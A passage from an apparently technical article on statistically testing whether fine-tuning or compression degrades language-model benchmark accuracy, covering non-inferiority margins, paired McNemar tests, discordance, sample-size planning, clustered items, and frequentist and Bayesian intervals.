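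Small losses can add up over successive drug trials, a problem medical statisticians call "biocreep". *Non-inferiority trials* (D'Agostino, Massaro and Sullivan, 2003) discusses how a slightly worse drug can become the standard for the next trial, in which a drug that is slightly worse again can pass. The FDA's guidance offers some protection by recommending a comparison drug with a well-defined effect, ideally one that has beaten a placebo in its own trials.

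For language models, the remedy is to keep the original weights as a fixed reference and compare every later version with them, so that all ten rounds share a single two-point margin. Dividing the two points among the rounds would also work in principle, but each test would then need about a hundred times as many items. The developer should never replace the reference with a weaker model, but should replace it when training produces a substantially better one, because later rounds could otherwise undo the improvement and still pass.

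### Whether every margin is arbitrary

Industry statisticians have made this objection to regulators for years. In its comments on the FDA's 2010 draft, EFSPI, a European federation of drug-industry statisticians, called the choice of how much of an effect to preserve "subjective and probably in many cases not well-understood". According to Citeline's *Final Guidance On Non-Inferiority Studies Lacks Industry-Sought Changes*, the FDA gave no new definition in the final version. The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on the choice of the non-inferiority margin*, which the new draft is meant to replace, says that no rule covers every clinical situation.

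Critics are right that choosing a margin takes judgement, but developers can't avoid that judgement by leaving the margin out. A report of "no significant loss" has an implicit margin, which depends on the size of the benchmark and not on how much loss is tolerable. In the 100-item example, any observed loss below about 6.8 points counts as non-significant, and with 30 items the threshold is about 12 points.

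Researchers who disagree about the margin can also report results for several. *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026) tested ten pairs of model designs against margins of 0.02, 0.03 and 0.05 in the models' error at predicting text. Five pairs were equivalent at 0.02, and all ten were equivalent at the two wider margins.

Some margins are clearly too large, even if the choice between two points and three is debatable for a particular model. If the original model gained six points over its predecessor, then with a margin of more than six, a fine-tuned version could pass while scoring below that predecessor.

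## Paired comparison and the number of items needed

A developer who has chosen a margin still needs a benchmark large enough to test it. The number of items required depends mainly on how many of them change from right to wrong, or from wrong to right, after fine-tuning. The two accuracies don't reveal this. In the 100-item example, suppose the item-by-item results are as follows:

| | Right after fine-tuning | Wrong after fine-tuning | Total |
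|---|---|---|---|
| Right before | 64 | 7 | 71 |
| Wrong before | 5 | 24 | 29 |
| Total | 69 | 31 | 100 |

After fine-tuning, the model got seven items wrong that it had previously got right, and five right that it had previously got wrong. Its score on the other 88 stayed the same. Comparing two models item by item like this is a *paired comparison*. The *discordance* is the share of items that one model gets right and the other gets wrong, here 12 per cent. Some researchers call it churn or the flip rate.

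### Why pairing reduces the error

To find the standard error of the difference, give each item a value of 1 if the model lost it, −1 if the model gained it and 0 if nothing changed. The average of these values is the observed loss, (7 − 5)/100, or two points. The variance of a set of numbers is the average of their squares minus the square of their average. Each changed item has a square of 1 and each unchanged item a square of 0, so the average of the squares is simply the discordance:

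variance per item = discordance − loss² = 0.12 − 0.02² = 0.1196

standard error = √(0.1196/100) = 0.0346, or 3.46 points

The earlier calculations assumed this standard error. When the loss is small, its square has little effect on it, and the standard error is very close to √(discordance/*N*).

The earlier figure of 6.5 points for separate sets of questions comes from adding the variances of the two scores, 0.71 × 0.29 and 0.69 × 0.31. The sum is 0.42 per item, which is three and a half times too large for paired results because it includes the variation in difficulty between items. A benchmark that happens to contain many hard questions lowers both models' scores, so most of the effect cancels when we subtract one from the other. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, calls the improvement from pairing "free" because it requires no extra questions.

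A paired comparison requires the item-by-item results. Scores of 71 and 69 out of 100 are compatible with any discordance from 2 per cent (two items lost, none gained) to 60 per cent (31 lost, 29 gained). The standard error of the difference could therefore be anything from 1.4 to 7.7 points, and a reader can't work it out from the two scores alone.

### Testing for a loss

The usual significance test for paired right-or-wrong answers is McNemar's test, published in 1947. *When LLMs Get Significantly Worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues at Amazon, 2026) recommends an exact, one-sided version for checking whether compression or a change of software has made a model worse. This version works equally well for fine-tuning.

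The test uses only the items that changed. If the two models are equally accurate, a changed item is as likely to be a gain as a loss, like the toss of a fair coin. The p-value is then the probability of at least as many losses as the researcher observed. In the example, the probability of seven or more losses among 12 changed items is 1,586/4,096, or about 0.39. A p-value below 0.05 would require at least ten losses among the 12, a net drop of eight points.

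Items whose scores don't change add nothing to this test. If the group deleted the 88 unchanged items, the loss would rise from 2 in 100 to 2 in 12, and its standard error under the null hypothesis would rise by the same factor. Kübler and colleagues conclude that researchers who want to detect a loss with less computation should leave out items that are unlikely to flip. They ran an 8-billion-parameter Llama model ten times on MMLU-Pro, with some randomness in its answers, to find the items whose scores never varied. Removing them cut the benchmark from 12,032 questions to 6,807. The shorter version still contained 86 per cent of the items that flipped under one kind of compression and 89 per cent of those that flipped under another.

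This shortcut is riskier for fine-tuning than for compression. Compression acts rather like noise, which mostly affects questions the model was already unsure about. Fine-tuning could also damage knowledge the model held firmly, and a trimmed benchmark might no longer contain the questions that would reveal the damage.

Unchanged items also affect whether a model passes with a given margin. Suppose the group added 100 easy questions that both versions answered correctly. McNemar's p-value would still be 0.39, but the measured loss would fall to one point, and the upper end of its 90 per cent interval would fall from 7.7 to 3.8 points. The fine-tuned model would now pass a non-inferiority test with a five-point margin, although its abilities had not changed. A margin in percentage points therefore has to refer to a particular set of items, and a developer who adds or removes items has to adjust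 it.

In their case study, Kübler and colleagues compared the Llama model with several compressed versions on six benchmarks totalling about 25,000 items. One version, which stored the model's cache of earlier text less precisely, failed 4.9 per cent of the items after the original had answered them correctly, and answered correctly 4.1 per cent that the original had failed, a net loss of 0.79 points. The paired test gave a p-value of 0.00002, while an analysis that ignored the pairing would not have distinguished the loss from chance. Another version, compressed to eight bits, differed from the original in correctness on almost as many items (8.7 per cent against 9.0), but its gains and losses nearly balanced and its score rose by 0.04 points.

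A total over several benchmarks can hide a loss on one of them. A third version had a p-value of 0.21 on the pooled items, but a test for the largest drop on any single benchmark gave 0.014. Kübler and colleagues flag a model if any of three such tests is significant, which they calculate could raise the false alarm rate from 5 to as much as 15 per cent.

Like any significance test, McNemar's can't prove that there was no loss. The eight-bit version had a p-value of 0.60, but its result is reassuring because the standard error is only 0.19 points. That puts the upper limit on the loss at −0.04 + 1.645 × 0.19, or about 0.3 points over all the benchmarks combined.

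### Gains and losses that cancel

Compression often changes many of a model's answers while hardly changing its score. Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) call these changes "flips" in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*. They tested six compression methods on seven benchmarks. Accuracy changed by no more than 2 per cent, but up to 13.6 per cent of the items flipped. On GSM8K, which requires multi-step reasoning, between 12 and 30 per cent of the items flipped for two of the methods.

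Gains nearly match losses, even though a right answer to a four-option question can change to any of three wrong ones, while a wrong answer can become right in only one way. Dutta and colleagues attribute this balance to the models' confidence. When their largest Llama 2 model answered an MMLU question correctly, it gave its top option on average 0.76 more probability than the runner-up, compared with 0.43 when it answered incorrectly. Small disturbances therefore changed its wrong answers more often. Under one four-bit method, 13.2 per cent of the wrong answers changed, against 5.0 per cent of the right ones, and a third or more of the changed wrong answers became correct.

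Singh, whose audit of compression claims found no margins set in advance, also measured this cancellation on a much larger scale. Singh collected public item-by-item results for 1,707 comparisons between an original model and a compressed version, each on one benchmark or part of one, with models from 1.3 billion to 405 billion parameters. The median discordance was 12.0 per cent, more than five times the median net change of 2.2 points. In 145 comparisons the two accuracies were identical, but in 128 of these the models got different items right. In the most extreme case, both versions of a model scored 42.9 per cent on 198 geography questions, although the compressed version lost 34 correct answers and gained 34 others.

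Most of these comparisons were too small to be conclusive. Among the more recent ones, 17 per cent demonstrated equivalence within two points, 6 per cent showed a significant difference, and 78 per cent showed neither.

Researchers disagree about whether a gain on one item should make up for a loss on another. Dutta and colleagues think a compressed model should behave like the original, and report that models with many flips did noticeably worse in written conversations. In *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025) similarly argue that remembering one American president doesn't make up for forgetting another. But Kübler and colleagues found that between 1.3 and 2.8 per cent of items flipped when they only reran the same model or moved it to different hardware or software. Some flips are therefore harmless noise, and there is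 no natural threshold for how many count as damage.

The net loss is the right quantity for a claim about accuracy. A developer who claims more broadly that fine-tuning preserved the model's capabilities should also report the lost and gained items separately, because seven losses that all involve geometry would mean something different from seven scattered ones.

### How many items a margin needs

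Suppose that fine-tuning truly cost nothing, and that the developer wants an 80 per cent chance of passing a non-inferiority test with margin *m*. The model passes if the observed loss plus 1.645 standard errors is less than *m*. The observed loss will vary around zero, and 80 per cent of the time it will be below 0.842 standard errors. The developer therefore needs a benchmark large enough that

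*m* = (1.645 + 0.842) × standard error

Replacing the standard error with √(discordance/*N*) and solving for *N* gives the planning formula:

*N* = (*z*ₐ + *z*ᵦ)² × discordance / *m*²

Here *z*ₐ is 1.645 for a 5 per cent chance of wrongly passing a model whose loss equals the margin, and *z*ᵦ is 0.842 for 80 per cent power. These values make the squared term about 6.18. At a discordance of 10 per cent, a margin of two points requires 6.18 × 0.10/0.02², or about 1,550 items. Halving the margin to one point would quadruple that number.

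Most developers cannot change the number of items in a benchmark, so it is more useful to solve the formula for the margin. The next table gives the smallest margin at which a harmless fine-tune would have an 80 per cent chance of passing.

| Benchmark | Items | Margin at 5% discordance (points) | At 10% | At 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME, one year | 30 | 10.2 | 14.4 | 20.3 |
| The 100-item example | 100 | 5.6 | 7.9 | 11.1 |
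| HumanEval | 164 | 4.3 | 6.1 | 8.7 |
| GPQA Diamond | 198 | 4.0 | 5.6 | 7.9 |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 5.0 |
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 1.5 | 2.2 | 3.1 |
| MMLU-Pro | 12,032 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 1.0 |

The AIME row is approximate, because the normal approximation behind the formula is poor when only about three items change. Even so, none of the small benchmarks comes near a two-point margin at any of these rates.

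These figures are also the most favourable, since they assume no loss. If fine-tuning really lowered the score by one point, the loss would be only one point inside a two-point margin. The formula would then use 1 instead of 2, and the number of items needed at 10 per cent discordance would rise from about 1,550 to about 6,200.

Miller reaches a similar scale by calculating how many items a researcher needs to detect a given difference. Detecting a difference of three points with 80 per cent power takes 969 items if the variance is equivalent to about 11 per cent discordance. Miller concludes that new benchmarks should have at least 1,000 questions. A non-inferiority test is one-sided, so it would need about 760 items with the same variance and a three-point margin.

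The formula needs a realistic figure for discordance to be useful. Singh gives figures for 11 groups of benchmarks, with tables of the number of items each would need. The next table gives the results for eight of these groups at a margin of two points. Its last column corrects an error in Singh's calculation.

| Benchmark | Median discordance under compression | Items by Singh's formula (correct for non-inferiority) | Items for two-sided equivalence, corrected |
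|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR (multi-step reasoning) | 3.4% | 519 | 720 |
| BIG-Bench Hard (mixed reasoning) | 4.4% | 681 | 940 |
| GPQA | 4.8% | 749 | 1,040 |
| MMLU-Pro | 5.3% | 827 | 1,150 |
| GSM8K | 7.7% | 1,184 | 1,640 |
| WinoGrande (common sense) | 9.2% | 1,416 | 1,960 |
| MMLU | 14.0% | 2,164 | 3,000 |
| MATH | 14.1% | 2,186 | 3,030 |
| All 1,707 comparisons | 12.0% | 1,855 | 2,570 |

Singh presents the counts in the third column as the number of items needed for a two-sided equivalence test with 80 per cent power. An appendix correctly explains why the 5 per cent error rate requires 1.645, but the value used for power, 0.842, is right only when a model can fail on one side. In a two-sided test, a model with no true change can fail by seeming to have lost or gained too much. For it to pass 80 per cent of the time, the chance of failing on each side must be only 10 per cent, which requires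 1.28. This raises the number of items by a factor of (1.645 + 1.28)²/(1.645 + 0.84)², or about 1.39. With Singh's counts, an equivalence test would have a power of about 60 per cent. A developer who claims only that the model didn't get worse can use Singh's counts unchanged.

Harder benchmarks don't necessarily need more items. The median original model scored 37 per cent on GPQA and 49 per cent on MMLU, yet MMLU needs nearly three times as many items because a larger share of them changed score. Pairing also saves more items when this share, called discordance, is low. Without pairing, Singh's method would require 7,233 items instead of 749 for GPQA, but only 2,671 instead of 1,184 for GSM8K.

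At the median rates in the table, GPQA Diamond's 198 items could support a margin of about 3.9 points, and MATH-500's 500 items could support a margin of about 4.2 points. Many comparisons would need wider margins. A quarter of the 1,707 comparisons had a discordance above 22.5 per cent, a rate at which a two-point margin would require about 3,500 items.

### Whether compression is a guide to fine-tuning

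The planning formula applies to any two models that answer the same items, including a model before and after fine-tuning. However, the discordance rates in the table may not hold for fine-tuning. Singh warns against applying them even to compression methods outside the collection, and advises researchers without a suitable rate to measure their own.

A compressed model should imitate the original, so its answers change by accident. Fine-tuning for safety is meant to change how a model responds, and its side effects can all shift answers in the same direction. Xie and colleagues reported losses of 15.8 points on MATH-500 and 9.9 on GSM8K after training on rephrased refusals. Discordance can't be smaller than the net change, so these losses alone put it above Singh's medians for MATH and GSM8K. That training did obvious damage, however, and a gentler method might change far fewer answers.

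Harmon and colleagues provide the broadest evidence on further training. They compared nearly 30 trained models with their starting points on 12 benchmarks, and counted losses and gains separately. Both counts were small for models that already followed instructions and had received a little extra training on worked reasoning. Heavier training gave mixed results. Models trained on a narrow set of programming problems lost many items and gained few, sometimes because they put the answer inside code, where the scoring program didn't find it. Training a raw model to follow instructions or to reason brought large gains in mathematics. This suggests that Singh's rates could be reasonable for light fine-tuning but much too low, or too balanced between gains and losses, for heavier training.

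Two other comparisons show how high discordance can go without compression. *Beyond the Mean* (2026) sampled ten answers per question from successive versions of Llama and Qwen models. About 79 per cent of the items for Llama and 72 per cent for Qwen showed no reliable change. The rest typically shifted by five answers out of ten for Llama and nine for Qwen, in both directions. A new version of a model usually involves far more training than a safety fine-tune, so these figures are probably closer to an upper limit. *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (2026) altered only the prompt. On a legal benchmark of about 48 test questions, between 13 and 17 outcomes changed, or 27 to 35 per cent of the test, although the net change was only one item. With that much discordance, a benchmark this short could support only a margin of 19 to 21 points.

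Guessing and random sampling also raise discordance without any change in ability. Two models that guess independently on four-option questions will score differently on 37.5 per cent of them, and Harmon and colleagues subtract an estimate of this effect from their counts. When Kübler and colleagues sampled the Llama model's answers with slight randomness, about 20 per cent of its MMLU-Pro scores flipped from one run to the next, compared with Singh's median of 5.3 per cent for MMLU-Pro under compression. A developer who tests with random sampling could therefore need nearly four times Singh's figure of 827 items, although averaging several answers to each question would reduce the number.

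Discordance seems to have a minimum even for a model that hasn't changed. *Exact on Paper* (2026) reordered the requests sent to an unaltered model and found that about 6 per cent of its MATH-500 scores flipped, against about 1.5 per cent on GSM8K. Even if fine-tuning changed nothing, a discordance of 6 per cent would limit the 500 items of MATH-500 to a margin of about 2.7 points.

The most reliable way to estimate discordance is a pilot that compares the original model with an early fine-tuned version made by the same recipe. A small pilot gives only a rough estimate. If 12 of 100 items change score, the 95 per cent interval for discordance runs from about 7 to 20 per cent, so a two-point margin could require anywhere from 1,100 to 3,100 items. Planning for the upper part of that range is sensible, because guessing too low makes an inconclusive result likely. It doesn't make a false claim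 of "no regression" more likely, because the developer calculates the final interval from the observed discordance.

### Items that come in groups

All these calculations treat items as independent, but many benchmarks contain groups of related items, such as several questions about one passage, one problem translated into ten languages, or several repairs to the same software. A model that misunderstands a passage may get every question about it wrong, so five questions about one passage provide less information than five unrelated questions.

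Miller found that accounting for the groups tripled the standard error on DROP, a reading comprehension test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. DROP was therefore about as informative as 1,000 independent questions. On MGSM, which has 250 mathematics problems, each in ten languages, the standard error nearly doubled, so the 2,500 items were about as informative as 700 independent ones. On RACE-H, another reading test, the standard error rose by only 10 per cent.

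The standard way to estimate the loss of information is the *design effect*. If each group has *g* items and the correlation between scores within a group is *ρ*, then

effective number of items = *N* / (1 + (*g* − 1) × *ρ*)

In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, Qiu (2026) tested this idea on GSM-Symbolic, a benchmark that generates many versions of an arithmetic problem by changing the names and numbers in a template. The correlation between problems from the same template was about 0.74, so a set of 100 problems, ten from each of ten templates, is equivalent to only 100/(1 + 9 × 0.74), or about 13, independent problems. Across repeated draws of these ten-template sets, the model's score had a standard deviation of 9.2 points, compared with 2.7 points for sets of 100 problems from 100 templates. Ordinary 95 per cent confidence intervals computed from the ten-template sets contained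 the true score only 51 per cent of the time.

The tasks in SWE-bench Verified come from 12 software projects and are much less alike, with a typical correlation below 0.04. Still, 40 tasks from two projects provided only about as much information as 26 tasks chosen at random.

Qiu's results, and Miller's for these three benchmarks, are for a single model's score. In a paired comparison, the design effect depends on whether the changes come in groups. If a passage is hard for both versions of a model, its difficulty cancels out, and the design effect may be much smaller. But fine-tuning could damage one skill that a whole group of items requires. Suppose the 100 items in the example consist of 20 passages with five questions each. If all 12 changes fall in different passages, the standard error remains close to 3.5 points. If five of the seven losses fall in one passage and all five gains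 in another, the standard error rises to 7.2 points, and the upper limit on the loss rises from 7.7 to nearly 14 points.

Miller's formula for this case adds up the changes within each group before squaring them. A developer can apply it to pilot data and use the result in place of the discordance in the planning formula. If the changes do cluster, the developer can add new passages or templates, because more questions about the existing ones help very little. With the correlation Qiu found in GSM-Symbolic, going from five to ten problems per template would double the length of the benchmark but reduce the standard deviation of a score by only about 2 per cent.

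## Intervals and prior knowledge when items are very few

Most calculations so far use the normal approximation, which assumes that chance errors follow a bell curve. This works well for MMLU-Pro, which has 12,032 questions, but badly for AIME, which has 30.

### Where the usual interval breaks down

The standard error is estimated from the observed score, so if a model answers all 30 questions correctly, the estimate is zero and the 95 per cent interval runs from 100 to 100 per cent. A model that would get 95 per cent of all such questions right has a 21 per cent chance of a perfect score on 30 of them, and the interval would then miss its true score. If the model gets 27 right, the interval runs from 79 to 101 per cent, which includes impossible values. Bowyer and colleagues found both faults in real results, on a 20-question test of tool use and on a 15-question AIME exam.

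One study tested confidence intervals on simulated benchmarks, where the model's true accuracy was known. It drew 100 true accuracies at random between 0 and 100 per cent, generated 200 sets of answers for each at four test lengths (3, 10, 30 and 100 items), and counted how often each kind of interval contained the true accuracy. Even at 100 items, the usual 95 per cent interval contained it only 92.5 per cent of the time, and shorter tests did worse. The bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the observed answers, also failed. When the observed score is perfect, every resample is perfect too, so the bootstrap shows no uncertainty at all.

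For a claim of no regression, this error can favour the developer. Tango (1998), in *Equivalence test and confidence interval for the difference in proportions*, simulated paired non-inferiority tests with a margin of ten points and a true loss of exactly ten. The normal-approximation test from the earlier sections should pass such a model 5 per cent of the time. With 30 items, and a change that broke some answers and fixed none, the test passed the model 18.7 per cent of the time. A model that has lost a tenth of its items will often, by luck, lose only one of the 30. Its observed loss is then 3.3 points with a standard error of 3.3, so the test statistic is (10 − 3.3)/3.3, or about 2.0, which is above the passing threshold of 1.645. With 80 items the false pass rate was still 8.7 per cent.

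### Intervals for one accuracy

Better intervals for a single accuracy have existed for decades. Wilson's, from 1927, includes every true accuracy that would make the observed score unsurprising, and it uses the standard error that each candidate accuracy implies. With *z* = 1.96 for 95 per cent, its ends are

[ *p* + *z*²/2*N* ± *z* × √( *p*(1 − *p*)/*N* + *z*²/4*N*² ) ] / (1 + *z*²/*N*)

The Clopper-Pearson interval uses exact binomial probabilities instead of the bell curve. It contains the true accuracy at least 95 per cent of the time, but is usually wider than necessary.

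To compute a Bayesian interval, a researcher starts with a *prior*, a distribution that describes what they believe before seeing the data, and uses the data to update it to a *posterior*. If the prior makes every accuracy from 0 to 100 per cent equally likely, the posterior after *S* right answers out of *N* is a Beta(1 + *S*, 1 + *N* − *S*) distribution. The middle 95 per cent of that distribution has a 95 per cent probability of containing the true accuracy, given the prior. Many people wrongly interpret an ordinary confidence interval this way.

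| Method | 95% interval, 27 of 30 right | 95% interval, 30 of 30 right |
|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation | 79.3 to 100.7 | 100 to 100 |
| Wilson | 74.4 to 96.5 | 88.6 to 100 |
| Clopper-Pearson | 73.5 to 97.9 | 88.4 to 100 |
| Beta posterior | 74.2 to 96.4 | 88.8 to 99.9 |

Bowyer and colleagues recommend Wilson's interval or the Beta posterior. Their main simulation somewhat favours the Bayesian method, because they drew the true accuracies from the same flat distribution that the method uses as its prior. When they drew them from narrower distributions, the Bayesian intervals were too wide on short tests, though this improved quickly with more items. In simulated benchmarks with few items that came in groups, even standard errors corrected for grouping gave intervals that were too narrow, while a Bayesian model that allows each group its own accuracy came close to the intended coverage.

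### Intervals for a paired difference

A comparison before and after fine-tuning needs an interval for the drop in score. Newcombe (1998), in *Improved confidence intervals for the difference between binomial proportions*, tested ten methods on 9,100 combinations of sample size (10 to 100 pairs) and true rates. The nominal 95 per cent interval from the normal approximation contained the true difference 85 per cent of the time on average. An "exact" method did worse, at 78 per cent. It uses only the items whose result changed, as McNemar's test does, and treats the observed proportion of such items as the true one. McNemar's test is still valid for testing whether there was any change, but it is a poor basis for an interval.

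Newcombe's simple method calculates a Wilson interval for each of the two accuracies and combines them, adjusting for the correlation between the paired results. Its coverage averaged 97 per cent and never fell below 90. Tango's interval includes every loss that a test would not reject when the standard error is calculated as if that loss were the true one. This prevents the interval from shrinking to zero width, since a true loss of eight points requires results to change on at least 8 per cent of items. In the simulation where the older test wrongly passed 18.7 per cent of models, Tango's method wrongly passed 4.4 per cent.

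For the 100-item example, with seven items lost and five gained, Tango's method raises the upper limit on the loss only from 7.7 to 8.2 points. The choice of method matters more when very few items change. Tango re-examined a trial of two ways to disinfect contact lenses, in which the results differed for only one of 44 patients. The original analysis had inferred equivalence from a p-value of 0.5. Tango rejected that reasoning, but his own test also supported equivalence, because the upper limit on the loss was 9.6 points, just under the ten-point margin. Free software calculates these intervals, and ratesci's *Paired contrasts* recommends a refinement of Tango's method.

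Bowyer and colleagues propose a Bayesian method for comparing two models on the same questions. It assigns each question two random numbers, one per model, and counts a model's answer as right if its number is positive. The two numbers are correlated to account for the question's difficulty. The method draws 10,000 combinations of two accuracies and a correlation from the prior, then weights each by how well it predicts the two-by-two table of results. In their simulations, this was the most reliable method for small paired comparisons.

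The method's prior suits two unrelated models better than a model and its fine-tuned version. The prior has an average correlation of one third and gives a correlation above 0.9 a probability of about 2 per cent. The 12 per cent discordance in the 100-item example implies a correlation of about 0.9. A developer who uses this method for a light fine-tune should therefore probably change that part of the prior, or accept intervals wider than necessary.

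### When no answer changes

The best result a developer could hope for is that every item keeps its score. The normal approximation then gives a loss of exactly zero with no uncertainty. But suppose that fine-tuning breaks 9.5 per cent of all questions of this kind. The chance that none of the 30 on the benchmark is among them is 0.905³⁰, or 5 per cent, so 30 unchanged items can't rule out that much damage. In general, the 95 per cent upper bound on the share of broken items is

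1 − 0.05^(1/*N*)

which is close to 3/*N*. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, urged surgeons to remember this "rule of three" when they read reports of operations without complications.

| Benchmark | Items, none changed | Upper bound on the share broken |
|---|---|---|
| AIME, one year | 30 | 9.5% |
| The 100-item example | 100 | 3.0% |
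| HumanEval | 164 | 1.8% |
| GPQA Diamond | 198 | 1.5% |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 0.6% |

The net loss in accuracy can't exceed the share of broken items, so these figures are upper limits on that loss too. Tango's approximate formula gives a slightly lower limit for AIME, 8.3 points. By the exact bound, a benchmark with no changes needs 59 items to support a margin of five points and 149 to support a margin of two.

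The bound also looks weaker when we count only the questions the original model answered correctly. If it got 21 of the 30 right, fine-tuning could break only those 21 answers, and the upper bound on the share it breaks is 13.3 per cent.

### The probability that the loss is within the margin

Developers and their readers usually want to know how likely it is that the loss is small. A Bayesian posterior gives that probability, and a p-value does not. For example, a developer could report that, given the data and the prior, the probability of a loss below the margin is 97 per cent.

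Bayesian statisticians call the range of differences too small to matter the *region of practical equivalence*. *A new Bayesian two-sample t-test for effect size estimation under uncertainty* (2019) credits the proposal to Kruschke and Liddell and describes a rule for accepting equivalence. Under this rule, the 95 per cent *highest-density interval*, which contains the most plausible values, must lie wholly inside the region. For a claim of no regression, the region needs a limit only on the loss side.

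Benavoli, Corani and colleagues (2016), in *Time for a Change*, apply the idea to classifiers, programs that sort data into categories. They treat a difference of less than one point as negligible, and declare two classifiers equivalent if the posterior probability of such a difference exceeds 95 per cent. In 540 comparisons on various datasets, significance tests found no significant difference in 341. The Bayesian rule declared equivalence in 74 of those and left the other 267 undecided.

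A 95 per cent threshold can be derived from how bad a wrong conclusion is compared with no conclusion. If a wrong conclusion is 20 times as bad, it is worth drawing a conclusion only when the probability of being right exceeds 95 per cent. A developer for whom an undetected regression would be 100 times as bad as an inconclusive report should require 99 per cent.

Without real prior information, a Bayesian analysis gives nearly the same numbers as an ordinary test, and only their interpretation differs. Benavoli and colleagues use a vague prior under which the posterior probabilities equal the corresponding one-sided p-values. In the 100-item example, the same approach gives an 81 per cent probability that the loss is below five points, which is one minus the non-inferiority test's p-value of 0.19.

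With an informative prior, the two approaches give different results. Knopov and Shvai note that the Bayesian method computes a posterior probability and does not control an error rate. A developer who claims "no regression" whenever its posterior probability exceeds 95 per cent may therefore wrongly pass more than 5 per cent of models whose loss equals the margin, and the exact share depends on the prior.

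### How much of the conclusion the prior supplies

Suppose a model answers 21 of 30 AIME questions correctly before fine-tuning and 20 after, because it now misses two that it had answered correctly and correctly answers one that it had missed. The margin is five points. A simple prior for this problem works like adding imaginary items to the real ones.

The flat prior adds three imaginary items, one lost, one gained and one unchanged, which makes every division of the questions among those outcomes equally likely. A prior that gives more weight to small changes might add 100 imaginary items, with two lost, two gained and 96 unchanged. The next table gives the probability under each prior that the true loss is below five points, for this result and two others.

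| Result on 30 items | Flat prior | Prior that expects small changes |
|---|---|---|
| None yet (prior alone) | 54.9% | 98.9% |
| No item changed | 90.3% | 99.7% |
| Two lost, one gained | 63.7% | 97.7% |
| Five lost, none gained | 7.3% | 71.5% |

With two items lost and one gained, the developer who expects small changes can report a probability of 97.7 per cent, which meets the usual threshold. But the developer's prior alone gave 98.9 per cent, and the benchmark result lowered it slightly, so the conclusion comes entirely from the prior.

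The last row is more worrying. The model's accuracy fell by almost 17 points, but with the informative prior, the probability that the true loss is below five points is still 71.5 per cent. That prior carries as much weight as 100 items, so the 30 real ones can't easily outweigh it. A cautious developer might give the flat prior a tenth of the weight, in case this fine-tune is unlike the others, but that lowers the probability only to 62 per cent.

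### Priors from earlier fine-tunes

The flat prior is not neutral either. It implies that two thirds of all items will change on average, whereas Singh found a median of 12 per cent under compression. Different vague priors can also give different bounds. If none of 30 items breaks, a uniform prior on the share of broken items gives a 95 per cent upper bound of 9.2 per cent, while Jeffreys' prior, another common vague prior, gives 6.2 per cent.

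In *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) consider cases in which an event has not yet occurred, and therefore recommend using all the available information. They add that a deliberately cautious bound may lead to a poor decision when someone later relies on it. For example, a company that assumes every light fine-tune might have broken 9 per cent of the model's answers could reject a useful safety improvement.

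Developers often have relevant information. Harmon and colleagues found few losses when models that already followed instructions received a little extra training. A laboratory that fine-tunes the same model every month can also fit a *hierarchical model* to its own records. It assumes that the true losses of similar fine-tunes vary around a common average, and estimates the average and the spread from all the fine-tunes together. *Statistical comparison of classifiers through Bayesian hierarchical modelling* (2016) uses this kind of model to compare classifiers.

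Suppose that earlier fine-tunes lost 0.5 points on average, and that their true losses had a standard deviation of one point. A new fine-tune lost two points on 100 items, with a standard error of 3.46. The hierarchical estimate weights each source by its precision, so the new result gets 8 per cent of the weight and the estimated loss is 0.6 points. The probability that the loss is below five points is over 99.9 per cent.

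An obvious objection is that using this prior assumes what the developer set out to show, that fine-tuning did little damage. Bowyer and colleagues chose flat priors partly to avoid such disputes. They acknowledge that an informative prior can narrow the interval, but point out that the necessary knowledge is usually unavailable or unreliable, and that an arbitrary choice introduces bias. The records of past fine-tunes may also be biased. If a laboratory discards badly damaged checkpoints and keeps results only for those it releases, its past fine-tunes will look less damaging than they were.

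The best argument for basing a prior on earlier fine-tunes is that their measured losses are evidence, and ignoring them would be wasteful. This is convincing when the new fine-tune uses much the same data and recipe as the old ones, but much less so for a new safety method, which is when researchers most need to show that capabilities were not reduced. The refusal training that lowered the MATH-500 score of Xie and colleagues' model by almost 16 points would have looked harmless to someone whose prior came from milder kinds of training.

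Even a good record of earlier fine-tunes may give too imprecise an estimate of the spread. The spread of one point in the example refers to true losses, but the laboratory observes only measured losses. If each earlier measurement also had a standard error of 3.46 points, the measured losses would have a spread of about 3.6 points, nearly all of it noise. With 20 earlier fine-tunes, the data would be compatible with a true spread from zero to about four points. If the true spread were four points, the new benchmark would get 57 per cent of the weight, the estimated loss would rise to 1.4 points, and the probability of a loss below five points would fall to 92 per cent, below the 95 per cent threshold for the claim.

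A developer who uses an informative prior should publish the data behind it, the probability it assigns to no capability loss before the benchmark is run, and the results under a flat prior and a more pessimistic one. If only the favourable prior supports the claim, the developer can still use that prior to decide whether to release a routine update, but shouldn't cite the benchmark as the evidence that no capability was lost.

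## Variation from sampled answers and numerical error

A model that answers 21 of 30 AIME questions correctly in one test may answer 19 or 23 correctly in the next, with the same weights. This variation between repeated tests of the same checkpoint on the same items is *decoding noise*. The earlier calculations included it without separating it from other causes. A developer can reduce decoding noise by averaging over more runs, but this does not remove the uncertainty that comes from having only 30 questions.

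### Answers chosen partly at random

A language model writes one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called *temperature* controls how random the choice is. At temperature 1 the software uses the probabilities as they are, and lower temperatures favour the more likely tokens. At temperature 0 it always picks the most likely token, which is called *greedy decoding*. Reasoning models write thousands of tokens before they answer, so a different choice near the start can lead to a different solution.

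Hochlehnert and colleagues tested nine small reasoning models 20 times each, changing only the random seed. Scores varied by up to 15 points on AIME 2024 and up to 13 on the 40 questions of AMC 2023. They describe 5 to 15 points as a standard deviation, but their results table lists standard deviations of 3.2 to 7.7 points for the same models on AIME 2024. The higher figures are probably differences between runs.

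Simple arithmetic gives a similar answer. If a model has a probability *p* of answering a particular question correctly, its score on that question has a variance of *p*(1 − *p*). This is zero for a question it always gets right or always gets wrong, and 0.25 for one it gets right half the time. The standard deviation of one run is

√( average of *p*(1 − *p*) / *N* )

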